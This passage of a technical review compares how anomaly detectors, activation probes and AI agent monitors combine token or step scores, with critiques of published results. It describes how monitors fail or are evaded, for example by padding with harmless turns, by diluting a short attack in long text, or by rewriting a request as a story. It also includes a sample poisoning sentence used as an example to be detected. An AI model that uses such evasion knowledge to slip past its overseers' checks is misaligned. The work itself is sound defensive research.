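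surprisal(xₜ) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A token's surprisal is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 if the probability was 0.001. Surprisal needs no labelled examples, but it measures only how unexpected a token is.

A token classifier learns from labelled text to score tokens for a specific property, such as being part of a threat. A probe does this with less compute because it uses activations that the language model has already computed. The simplest probe scores each token by taking the dot product of its activation vector and one learned vector.

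Suppose a relative leaves a carer a 2,000-token letter about meals, cleaning and the Wi-Fi. The letter includes the sentence "Once he is asleep, put the whole bottle of pills in his tea and then delete this message." That sentence is about 20 tokens, or 1% of the letter. A token classifier gives each token in the sentence a score of 0.7, the harmless word "bleach" in the cleaning notes 0.9, and every other token 0.02.

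| Summary | Letter without the sentence | Letter with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of the 20 highest | 0.064 | 0.71 |

Only the top-20 average changes much, and even it would work poorly if the token score were surprisal. The sentence about the pills is plain English and easy to predict, but the Wi-Fi password is close to random, so the password would account for most of the top 20 scores whether or not the letter mentioned pills.

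### Strange words and strange documents

*Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenCore, a detector that scores every word of a document. It stores the embedding (a vector that represents a word in its context) of every word in a set of ordinary documents. A new word's score is the distance from its embedding to the nearest stored one, and the document's score is the plain mean of its word scores.

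Cao and colleagues tested their method on text messages with inserted gibberish, restaurant reviews in which negative remarks counted as anomalies, and sentences with grammatical errors. The AUROC for whole documents was 0.959 on the reviews but only 0.586 on the messages, even though a string like "jasdhnjsdb" is easy for a reader to spot. They warned that whole-document scores can dilute anomalies and left the choice of summary statistic as an open problem.

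*DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, September 2026) gives each word one score for oddities in its form and local structure, such as strange characters or repeated words, and another for how badly it fits its context. It converts both scores to p-values against ordinary words and takes −ln p to put them on one scale. A small network then learns to combine them into a single word score.

DiFA computes four summaries of a document's scores: the maximum, a top-k average, log-sum-exp (a smooth relative of the maximum) and an adaptive pooling rule. A second small network takes as input these four summaries, the mean, the document's length and some measures of how peaked the scores are, and outputs four weights that add up to 1. The document score is the weighted average of the four summaries.

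The networks need anomalies to learn from, but the training documents are all normal, so Qian and colleagues created artificial anomalies. They altered a single word in some documents to produce concentrated anomalies and several words at once in others to produce diffuse ones. These examples were meant to teach the network to rely on peaks for concentrated anomalies and on broader summaries for diffuse ones.

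The table compares the learned mixture with fixed summaries of the same word scores. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the PR-AUC.

| Document score | Messages | Reviews | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore, mean | 0.586 / 0.207 | 0.959 / 0.750 | 0.655 / 0.262 | 0.734 / 0.406 |
| DiFA, mean | 0.797 / 0.363 | 0.933 / 0.432 | 0.758 / 0.335 | 0.830 / 0.377 |
| DiFA, maximum | 0.895 / 0.484 | 0.971 / 0.880 | 0.706 / 0.298 | 0.857 / 0.554 |
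| DiFA, top-k average | 0.871 / 0.456 | 0.973 / 0.816 | **0.769** / 0.354 | 0.871 / 0.542 |
| DiFA, learned mixture | **0.907 / 0.524** | **0.978 / 0.889** | 0.731 / **0.379** | **0.872 / 0.597** |

By average AUROC, about two thirds of DiFA's gain over TokenCore came from better word scores, and the mixture beat the plain top-k average by only 0.001. By PR-AUC, the whole gain came from the change of summary, because DiFA with the mean as its summary did slightly worse than TokenCore. PR-AUC depends more on the top-ranked documents, which are the ones that set off alarms.

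The mean had a higher AUROC than the maximum only on the grammar data, where every item is a single sentence. One wrong word in a ten-word sentence is 10% of the item, so averaging dilutes its score only slightly. The differences on this dataset are also uncertain, because it has just 30 faulty sentences and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06.

Learning the weights has its own risks. On the grammar data, DiFA's form score alone ranked individual words with an AUROC of 0.944, but combining it with the context score lowered this to 0.874. Training on artificial anomalies had evidently led the network to give the context score too much weight. The mixture's weights also depend on the word scores, so a document's score may not rise when one of its words becomes more suspicious.

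Averaging can hide a signal even before words are scored. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIM* that a distance computed over all the dimensions of an embedding can hide a deviation in a few of them. Their detector splits each embedding into blocks and learns how the blocks relate.

### What average surprisal measured in workplace logs

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined a detector that uses the mean throughout. The data are simulated logs of an organisation's computer activity, with scripted incidents in which employees misuse their access. The detector is a language model, Qwen3-8B, that Angdembay trained further on the logs of harmless employees. Each working day becomes a text, and its anomaly score is the average surprisal of the tokens:

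s(x) = (1/|T|) Σ −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum over the scored positions T.

Each day's text contains lines about the employee, such as job and personality fields, and lines about what the employee did, so the score is a weighted average of the surprisal of the profile and the surprisal of the behaviour. Angdembay scored the two parts separately and measured a pooled and a within-user AUROC for each. The pooled AUROC compares incident days with everyone's normal days, and the within-user AUROC compares each of the 70 insiders' incident days only with that insider's own normal days.

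| Tokens in the average | Pooled AUROC | Within-user AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The full score partly measured who the employee was, because hard-to-predict job or personality fields raised a person's score every day, including days on which nothing happened. Leaving the profile tokens out of the average improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. It did not completely remove the profile's influence, because the model still reads those lines before predicting the behaviour. When Angdembay gave a day another employee's profile, the surprisal of the same behaviour went up.

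A top-k average would not have solved this problem, because if the least predictable tokens are in the profile, they stay in the tail every day and may displace the behaviour tokens. The team has to decide which tokens are relevant before it chooses a summary. It can also standardise each day's score against the same person's earlier days, as described earlier for documents of different lengths. The result for behaviour tokens shows that a plain mean can rank items fairly well when most of the tokens are relevant.

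### Probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

The dilution problem is much larger in the prompts that Kramár and colleagues studied at Google DeepMind. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by placing a request before, after or inside a collection of code repositories. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The original attack requests had fewer than 10,000, so an attack filled at most about 1% of a prompt of that length.

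In the formulas, xⱼ is the activation vector of token j, and yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to xⱼ. The vectors w, v and q are learned. Token j's score is v·yⱼ, and its attention weight is aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ).

| Probe | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ |
| Attention | Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ |
| MultiMax | the highest v·yⱼ in the prompt |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest value of Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ over any ten neighbouring tokens |

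Every probe except the mean probe uses ten "heads", each with its own v and, where needed, its own q, and sums their results. MultiMax is therefore a sum of ten maxima, which differs from a top-10 average because all ten maxima may come from the same token.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table shows the share of errors on new prompts.

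| Monitor | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 13.69% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 9.98% |
| MultiMax | 7.76% | 0.4% | 15.31% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.23% | 3.03% | 8.58% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.17% | 1.34% | 9.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.58% |

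Most of the rates for missed long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 attacks. If so, the rolling probe missed seven and the mean missed 229. Small differences in that column are weak evidence, but the mean clearly failed.

Attention weighting prevents dilution on short prompts but not on long ones. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens, each with 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack gets 69% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.2% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed most attacks, although they describe its problem as too many alarms on long prompts.

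MultiMax avoids this dilution because ordinary tokens can't lower a maximum. But each head takes its maximum over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each extra head adds another chance for an ordinary token to score high. This may be why the version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 7.76% for the version with ten. The rolling probe limits both dilution and false positives, because it weights each token relative to only nine neighbours and averages a single high score with the others in its window.

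In the fifth row of the table, the plain attention probe did about as well as the rolling one after training on long prompts. A weighted average over a million tokens can therefore work if the probe learns to give the attack enough weight. To give 100 attack tokens half of the total weight, q·yⱼ has to be about 2.2 higher for them than for ordinary tokens in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and about 9.1 higher in a prompt of 900,000. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, however. The rolling rule avoids that expense, but its results don't prove that averages are unsuitable for long text.

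Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt. The rolling probe's weighted error over all their tests was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. A combined system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

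None of these summaries helps when the token scores themselves are low. The rolling probe missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

### The opposite result on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues reached a different ranking in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether a conversation could lead to significant harm, as a request for medical advice might. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and conversations in which an AI uses tools.

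The best probes used the mean, attention weights or softmax weights. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means did worse. Both did nearly as well as the best probes on one dataset of doctor-patient conversations, which McKenzie and colleagues suggest may depend more on specific words. Its test split has only 86 conversations, so the exception isn't strong evidence.

They explain the ranking by arguing that the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context, which a probe misses if it relies on a few high scores. Even their attention probe sometimes reacted to a single word. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency".

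Together with the Gemini study, this suggests using peak scores when the danger is a local passage and average scores when it depends on the context. The two studies can't establish that rule on their own because they differ in concept, language model, training data and measure of success, and their texts differ in length by a factor of thousands.

The Gemini results on short prompts also count against the simplest version of the rule. An attack fills much more of a short prompt, and there the mean missed 13.69% of plain attack requests, while MultiMax missed 15.31%. The mean missed almost every attack surrounded by code, although the harm was of the same kind and only its share of the text had changed. The mean also did poorly without long stretches of code, missing 70.48% of short attacks altered with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and 63.32% of attacks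 that built up over several turns of a conversation.

McKenzie and colleagues found the converse on their own task. The attention probe's score fell when they put a request for help with harassing people after a request for a travel itinerary. A high-stakes request can therefore also occupy only part of a text, and the harmless text around it then dilutes the score.

Running the same probes on both kinds of data is a better test. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) does this with three language models, using conversations about chemical and biological weapons as well as the high-stakes datasets. The weapons conversations average about 3,000 tokens and the high-stakes ones about 300.

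Their own probe uses a true top-k average during training. It averages the token scores in every window of 16 neighbouring tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. An extra penalty discourages isolated peaks in harmless conversations. In use, the probe replaces the top-k step with a running average that gives recent windows more weight.

He and colleagues compared it with a probe that combines the same windows with softmax weights, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. On chemical weapons, the new probe scored 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 percentage points higher on the three models. On the high-stakes data, it scored 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3 points higher, but trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. This fits the idea that concentrating on a few windows helps less when the whole context matters.

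Sharper peaks are not always better for harmful requests. When He and colleagues tested the components of their method on the chemical data, the rolling probe from the Gemini study ranked last.

| Training rule | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling means with attention | 70.1% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Softmax-weighted windows | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Average of the top eight windows | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
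| The same, with the penalty on peaks | **81.7%** | **76.2%** | **78.1%** |

This is probably because harmless chemists use the same terms as people who want to make a weapon. A few alarming words are therefore not enough to distinguish the two reliably, and the probe has to use evidence from a longer stretch of text. He and colleagues report that even their own method does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

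The top-eight rule requires less evidence than it seems to, because the windows overlap. A single token with an extreme score raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it, so that token alone may account for the eight highest scores. Even when it doesn't, eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens. This may partly explain why the rule on its own gained only 1.2 to 2.1 points over softmax weighting, with results on Llama varying by 2.8 points between runs. Requiring windows that don't overlap would be closer to the stated aim.

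He and colleagues also suggest that results are weaker on high-stakes data because the concept is loosely defined and the texts are short. Their comparison can't separate this explanation from the need for context, because the two kinds of data differ in all of these respects. A cleaner experiment would be to add harmless text to the high-stakes conversations until each is 100 times as long, then check whether the mean still performs best.

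In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI built probes on GPT-4o's activations for tasks such as detecting harassment and violence. Averaging the activations over all the tokens did substantially worse than using the last token alone, whereas the last token did badly for McKenzie and colleagues. A probe that reads only the last token can still use the context, because that token's activation can carry information from everything before it, particularly if the prompt ends with a question about the passage, as it did in some of Tillman and Mossing's experiments.

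The evidence supports the distinction between local passages and context only in a modified form. A team should choose a summary by how much of the text the relevant tokens fill and how often harmless texts contain equally high scores, because the type of harm is a poor guide. Rolling windows or a top-k average suit a small share of relevant tokens better than the mean does, and longer windows or a larger k are preferable when harmless peaks are frequent. The mean is a good choice if the relevant tokens fill most of the text, as they may in a conversation of 300 tokens.

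### True top-k averages and their relatives

Most of these systems do not use a top-k average to decide on an alarm.

| System | Summary | A true top-k average? |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Angdembay | Mean | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Learned mixture of four summaries | Yes, as one of the four |
| Kramár and colleagues | Maximum of rolling weighted means | No, a relative |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Attention or softmax weights, or the mean | No |
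| He and colleagues | Top eight windows in training, running average in operation | Yes, but only in training |

*AP-OOD*, a detector for unfamiliar text, also belongs with the relatives, since *AP-OOD* replaces the average over tokens with attention weights.

An older method averages a tail of token scores directly. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* to find out whether a model had seen a given text in training. It takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

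Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum over the set E of least likely tokens.

Apart from the minus sign, this is the sample CVaR of surprisal at α = k/100. Shi and colleagues used k = 20, which averages the 400 highest-surprisal tokens in a 2,000-token text. A *low* tail average suggests that the model has seen the text, whereas an alarm would respond to a high one. Unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and text from the training data should contain fewer of them.

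Min-K% Prob did 7.4% better than earlier methods on the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built. A later variant, Min-K%++, compares each token's log-probability with those of the alternatives at the same position and improved on Min-K% Prob. But *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that methods of this kind barely beat guessing in most settings when the seen and unseen texts came from the same source.

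A flaw in the original benchmark made the task easier. Its seen texts were Wikipedia articles about older events, and its unseen texts were articles about recent events. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a classifier could separate such texts better than the published methods without using the language model, for instance by looking at the dates mentioned in the texts.

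## Scoring an AI agent's sequence of actions

A monitor for an AI agent combines scores much as a text monitor does, with one score per action instead of one per token. But each action changes what the agent sees and does next, so later steps depend on earlier ones. The monitor often has to decide before an action runs, with only part of the session available.

### Maximum, moving average and noisy-or

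Let rⱼ be the risk score of step j, between 0 and 1. The simplest session score is the highest rⱼ. Another is the highest value reached by a moving average over the last few steps. A third rule, noisy-or, treats the scores as probabilities of independent accidents and computes the chance of at least one:

R = 1 − Π(1 − rⱼ).

The table applies the three rules to four invented sessions. In the first, the agent does one terrible thing. In the second, it does many slightly worrying things, such as copying a customer list a few rows at a time. The other two are harmless.

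| Session | Maximum | Highest five-step average | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe step: one score of 0.8, nineteen of 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.168 | 0.835 |
| Many mild steps: twenty scores of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.878 |
| Harmless, one odd step: one score of 0.2, nineteen of 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.339 |
| Harmless and long: two hundred scores of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.866 |

The maximum catches the session with the severe step but misses the one with mild steps, because any threshold low enough to flag a score of 0.1 also flags the harmless session with an odd step. The moving average catches both dangerous sessions at a threshold between 0.048 and 0.1. Noisy-or also catches both, but it ranks the long harmless session above the one with the severe step.

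Noisy-or also overstates the risk when the steps share a cause. If all twenty mild scores reflect the same 10% chance that one file is confidential, the chance of a leak is 10%, but noisy-or gives 88%.

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) combines the risks of an agent's skills with a weighted geometric mean instead of a product to avoid the length problem. With equal weights, however, dilution returns, and the severe session scores 0.086, lower than the mild session's 0.1.

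A cumulative sum handles length better. *SafeDream* (2026) uses one to detect attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It converts each risk score to log-odds, Λ = ln(r/(1 − r)), subtracts the average κ for ordinary conversations, and adds up the excess:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

With κ set to the log-odds of 0.01, the severe step adds 6.0, each mild step adds 2.4 and the odd step adds 3.2. The long harmless session stays at zero. A threshold of 5 therefore flags the severe step immediately and the mild session at its third action, with no false alarm. Real scores fluctuate, and if κ equals the ordinary average, the fluctuations alone tend to make the sum grow with the length of the session. A slightly higher κ prevents this.

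*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) adds a bonus for persistence to the highest turn score. The bonus is 0.45 times the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern, and there are smaller bonuses for variety and escalation. Four turns scoring 0.5 each give 0.95, above the threshold of 0.7, whereas any weighted average of them gives 0.5 however long the attack lasts. On 10,654 conversations, the rule caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations.

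However, using a share of turns makes this rule vulnerable to padding. If the attacker adds twelve harmless turns to those four, the score falls to 0.61 and the attack goes undetected. Also, nearly all the test attacks were synthetic, built from sentences in the detector's own categories. On two other datasets, where the attacks use innocuous language, the rule caught none of the attacks.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies noisy-or to three summaries instead of to every step: the immediate danger of the next action, an exponential moving average of longer-term risk, and the average of that risk over a recent window. There are always three inputs, so the score doesn't rise just because a session is long. The guard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long sessions, but a guard that stopped every session at the first step would score 100% on this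 measure. A separate live test is more informative. In that test, the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness at a safety rate of 72.92%.

### What the agent experiments say about dilution

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) represented each step of an agent's plan as an embedding, averaged the embeddings, and ran standard anomaly detectors on the average. The best detector reached an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.69. Advani says the score was low because averaging hid the one to three bad steps that GPT-5 had inserted into each anomalous plan. A recurrent network that reads the steps in order and compares the plan with the task reached 0.88 and 0.94 on the paper's two datasets. It took 32 milliseconds per plan, while language models used as judges took more than 550.

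The averaged embeddings' score of 0.69 is only slightly better than the F1 of 0.63 that comes from flagging every plan in a test set of 836 anomalous and 1,000 good ones. Two of the three standard detectors scored below 0.63. Dilution is only one possible reason for the gap between these detectors and the new network, which also differs in its training and its use of the task. The experiments did not test a maximum or top-k average over steps. The new network reads the steps in order but still did worse on long plans, with F1 falling from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more. It caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but these contained no good plans, so its false-alarm rate on them can't be measured.

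The maximum can also fail when an attack is harmful only as a whole. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested such attacks in conversations instead of tool calls. They built 1,200 conversations of eight user turns, half of them attacks of this kind. One simple detector measured how far each turn had drifted from the opening topic and took the maximum. Its AUROC was 0.553, barely better than guessing. A sliding window scored 0.538, and a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, scored 0.993.

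Maximum drift's overall AUROC of 0.553 combines opposite results for different types of attack. It ranked attacks that split a forbidden request into pieces almost perfectly (0.992), and attacks that gradually wear down refusals perfectly (1.000). For attacks that assemble a profile of a person, its AUROC was 0.000, meaning every harmless conversation in that group had drifted further than every attack. Summarizing drift differently can't fix this, because the underlying score is higher for harmless conversations than for attacks.

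CRA-Net's session score is also a maximum over turns. It does better because each turn's score covers the whole conversation so far, so the many mild steps have accumulated before the maximum is taken. But its accuracy depended heavily on the attacks being familiar. When Mishra and colleagues paraphrased the conversations, its AUROC fell to 0.829. When they left the profile-building attacks out of training, its AUROC on those attacks was 0.000.

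Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, use a true top-k average over an agent's steps:

session score = (1 − w) × top-k average + w × maximum.

The step risk is the largest of four signals, including repetition and a mismatch between a tool call and its result. On customer-service tasks, the session score predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.673 and 0.809, better than all four alternatives in each of nine settings. The ablation compares ways to combine the four signals within a step, so it doesn't show whether the top-k average beats the mean or the maximum over steps. Failure here means an unfinished task, which is usually much less serious than a harmful action.

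Tayebati and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of failure. If each step's chance of failure is at most c times its risk score, and the scores outside the tail add up to at most η, the bound is cK times the expected top-K average, plus cη. With c = 1, five steps in the tail (K = 5) and an expected average of 0.2, the bound is at least 100%.

### A risk limit for whole sessions

In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) give noisy-or a guarantee by treating the whole session as one calibration item. They show that the noisy-or score lies between the maximum and the sum of the step risks. An auditor labels each calibration session as failed or not, counting errors in retrieval and tool use as well as in the final answer. The method then uses conformal risk control, described earlier, to set the highest session score it accepts.

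With 99 calibration sessions and a target risk of 0.08, the method can accept at most seven failed ones. The probability that the next session both fails and gets through is then at most 8%. This guarantee requires whole sessions to be exchangeable, but steps within a session may depend on each other in any way. It would also hold for any other session score, though a worse score would make the method stop more harmless sessions.

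In the main live test, an agent retrieved passages and sometimes called a counting tool. The second half of the test had harder retrieval and more tool tasks, so exchangeability no longer held. In that half, the risk was 0.355 for a rule calibrated only on final answers and 0.055 for the full method. A fixed threshold on the session score had a risk of 0.229, so noisy-or alone was not enough. The full method also gives more weight to calibration sessions that resemble current ones and becomes more cautious when few do.

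The full method stopped 86.4% of the harder tasks and accepted 13.6%. Accepted failures made up 5.5% of all these tasks, so about 40% of the sessions it accepted had failed somewhere. Risk by this definition can be low mainly because the monitor accepts very few sessions, so Opoku and Banahene recommend reporting the intervention rate alongside the risk. Reporting the failure rate among accepted sessions would also be useful.

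### A shared budget for tail risk

The session scores so far describe steps the agent has already proposed or taken. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, look instead at the possible outcomes of the next action. Their system, TAS, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. The system keeps a record of the user's request, everything that has happened since, and the cost so far.
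2. The language model generates K = 200 possible outputs for that action.
3. A scorer gives each output a safety cost.
4. The system sorts the costs and takes a weighted average of the worst 5%, which its formula makes 11 samples. This is a spectral risk measure.
5. It compares the result with what remains of a budget of 20 for the session. If the tail risk is lower, the action runs. If the two are equal, the action runs and the session then ends. If the tail risk is higher, the system rejects the action and asks for another. After several failed attempts, such as three, it gives a safe standard reply and stops.

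Suppose an agent has used 9 of its 20 units and wants to email a report. Ten sampled versions of the email have costs of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 6, 12 and 18. The mean is 4.6, well within the remaining 11. To show the weighting, take the worst three instead of the worst 5%. The paper's exponential weights are then about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, which gives

0.30 × 6 + 0.33 × 12 + 0.37 × 18 ≈ 12.4.

TAS rejects the email, but would have allowed it at the start of the session, when all 20 units were left. With ten samples and a 5% tail, only the 18 would count, and neither decision would change.

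Pan and colleagues tested TAS on Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant instructions in the user's prompt (direct injection) or in material the agent reads (indirect injection). With Llama3-70B, the share of successful attacks fell from 87.75% to 43.50% under direct injection and from 45.50% to 13.95% under indirect injection. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose slightly, from 55.50% to 58.25%.

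On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 3.93% of attacks succeeded, down from 47.51%. The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 36.68%, which it describes as the share of benign cases wrongly flagged, but the figure is the share of tasks left unfinished for any reason. It is exactly 100% minus the share of tasks completed, and an agent with no defence, which flags nothing, gets 43.26% by the same measure. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore unknown.

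### How much the tail contributes

The ablations remove one part of TAS at a time. The table gives the share of successful attacks under direct injection.

| Version | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.75% | 55.50% |
| Full TAS | 43.50% | 40.35% |
| Mean cost instead of tail | 69.75% | 71.75% |
| No spectral weights | 50.50% | 67.50% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 66.25% | 68.50% |
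| No budget | 87.75% | 73.25% |

Replacing the tail average with the mean makes a large difference, but this may partly be because the mean version was more lenient, not because the tail measure is better. The mean is always lower than the tail average, and the budget apparently stayed at 20. In the email example, the mean version would have compared 4.6 with the budget instead of 12.4. A fairer test would lower the budget for the mean until both versions blocked the same share of harmless actions.

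Other rows are hard to explain. Without a budget, TAS has no basis for rejecting anything, so it should perform like an undefended agent. It does with Llama3-70B, but with GPT-4o, attacks succeed 18 percentage points more often than with no defence, a larger gap than the 15-point improvement from full TAS. Removing the spectral weights raised GPT-4o's attack rate by 27 points, even though the weights differ by only about 5% between the mildest and the worst cost in the tail, so making them equal would barely change the result. Something besides the named component probably changed between versions, perhaps the prompt.

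The tail also can include only outputs that were sampled. An output with a probability of 1% has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 samples, but one with a probability of 0.1% has only an 18% chance. Even if a disastrous output is sampled, averaging can dilute it. If one output scores 120 and the other 199 score 1, the tail risk is about 12, and a fresh budget allows the action.

Drawing more samples can't help with dangers that are the same in every sample. The 200 outputs show what the agent's language model might write, but not whether a file it is about to delete is the only copy. If planted text makes the model write the same harmful command every time, all 200 scores are about equal. The tail average is then about the same as the mean, and the decision depends entirely on how the scorer rates that command.

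### The cost scorer

The scorer combines fixed rules with a rating from GPT-5-mini. The rules match words in the tool's name and arguments, then multiply a base score by factors for writing, sending, irreversible actions, outside recipients and personal data. Reading a file scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An email to an outside address counts as critical whatever it contains, and scores at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9, nearly twice the budget for the whole session.

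GPT-5-mini's rating adjusts these figures, but they show how much the rules can affect the result before any tail measure is applied. Under the rules alone, fifty harmless file reads would use up the entire budget, so this method penalizes long sessions, as noisy-or does. An agent that leaked a secret through a tool called "search" might use very little of the budget.

GPT-5-mini's prompt also has an optional field for the attack's goal. If this field was filled in during the experiments, the scorer had information that no real monitor would have.

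No ablation removes or replaces the scorer. Pan and colleagues did change 10% of its scores at random. The average attack rate rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel out over 200 samples, whereas a scorer that always underrates one dangerous tool makes the same error in every sample. The paper's plots of tail risk don't test for such consistent errors either, because they measure risk with the same scorer that TAS uses to block actions.

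### Tail risk of a step and of a session

TAS is meant to keep the tail risk of the whole session within the budget, but checking one step at a time doesn't do this. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of a loss of 40 and otherwise no loss. At α = 0.05, each action has a CVaR of 0.01 × 40 / 0.05 = 8.

These add up to 400, but the CVaR of the session's total cost is only about 92, because even the worst 5% of sessions contain two or three accidents, not fifty. Subadditivity ensures that the sum is never lower than the CVaR of the total, so limiting the sum would be safe but far too strict.

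TAS subtracts each completed step's actual cost from the budget and compares only the next action's tail risk with the remainder. It doesn't add up tail risks across actions, so a risky action that turns out well doesn't reduce the budget. In this example, the budget stays at 20 until there is an accident, and each action's tail risk is 8, so TAS approves every action. The chance of an accident somewhere in the 50 actions is 39.5%. An accident costs 40 and ends the session, so the average cost of the worst 5% of sessions is 40, twice the budget.

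To estimate the session's tail directly, the system would have to simulate many complete continuations before each action. With 200 continuations of up to 50 steps, one decision could require 10,000 model outputs. Noisy-or needs much less computation, provided that each action's accident probability is known and accidents are roughly independent. The monitor applies it to every action approved so far, including those that turned out well. If each action has a 1% chance of an accident, the combined probability is 4.9% after five actions and 5.9% after six, so a 5% limit would stop the agent before the sixth.

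## Estimating events rarer than the test sample

A safety test usually contains no example of a very rare event, and the same is true of the 200 outputs that TAS samples for each action. If one session in a million ends in disaster, a test of 1,000 sessions has a 99.9% chance of containing no disasters, while a service that runs a billion sessions will have about 1,000 disasters.

For any k, the top-k average of such a test includes only harmless sessions and can't exceed the highest score in the sample. When α is below 1/1,000, the tail holds only part of one score, so the sample CVaR equals that highest score whether α is one in 2,000 or one in a million. The standard error from the section on computing the tail average doesn't account for this limit, since it covers only the part of the tail that the sample reached.

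### What a clean test rules out

If n independent sessions all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. When each session fails with probability p, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

For 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A service with a million sessions a day could therefore have up to 3,000 failures a day without contradicting the test results. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires 3 million clean tests drawn from the same mix of sessions as the deployment.

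The 3/n rule also gives an upper limit on CVaR. After a clean test of 1,000 sessions, the rule puts the share of harmful sessions at no more than 0.3%. If harm is scored from 0 to 1, CVaR(0.05) is then at most 0.003/0.05 = 0.06. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gave a looser limit of 0.77 for the same test because it has to hold at every score level at once. When α is 0.3% or less, the limit from the 3/n rule is 1, the worst possible harm, so the test can't rule out any value of CVaR.

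### Extrapolating the tail

To estimate anything more extreme than the data, we need an assumption about how the tail continues. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large values, offers one that holds for many distributions.

Its first main result concerns the maximum of a large sample. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families: Fréchet for heavy tails, Weibull for scores with an upper limit, and Gumbel for cases in between, such as the normal distribution. The second result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns all the scores above a high threshold u. As *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) explains, the same condition on the maximum implies that these scores approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

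P(S > u + y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

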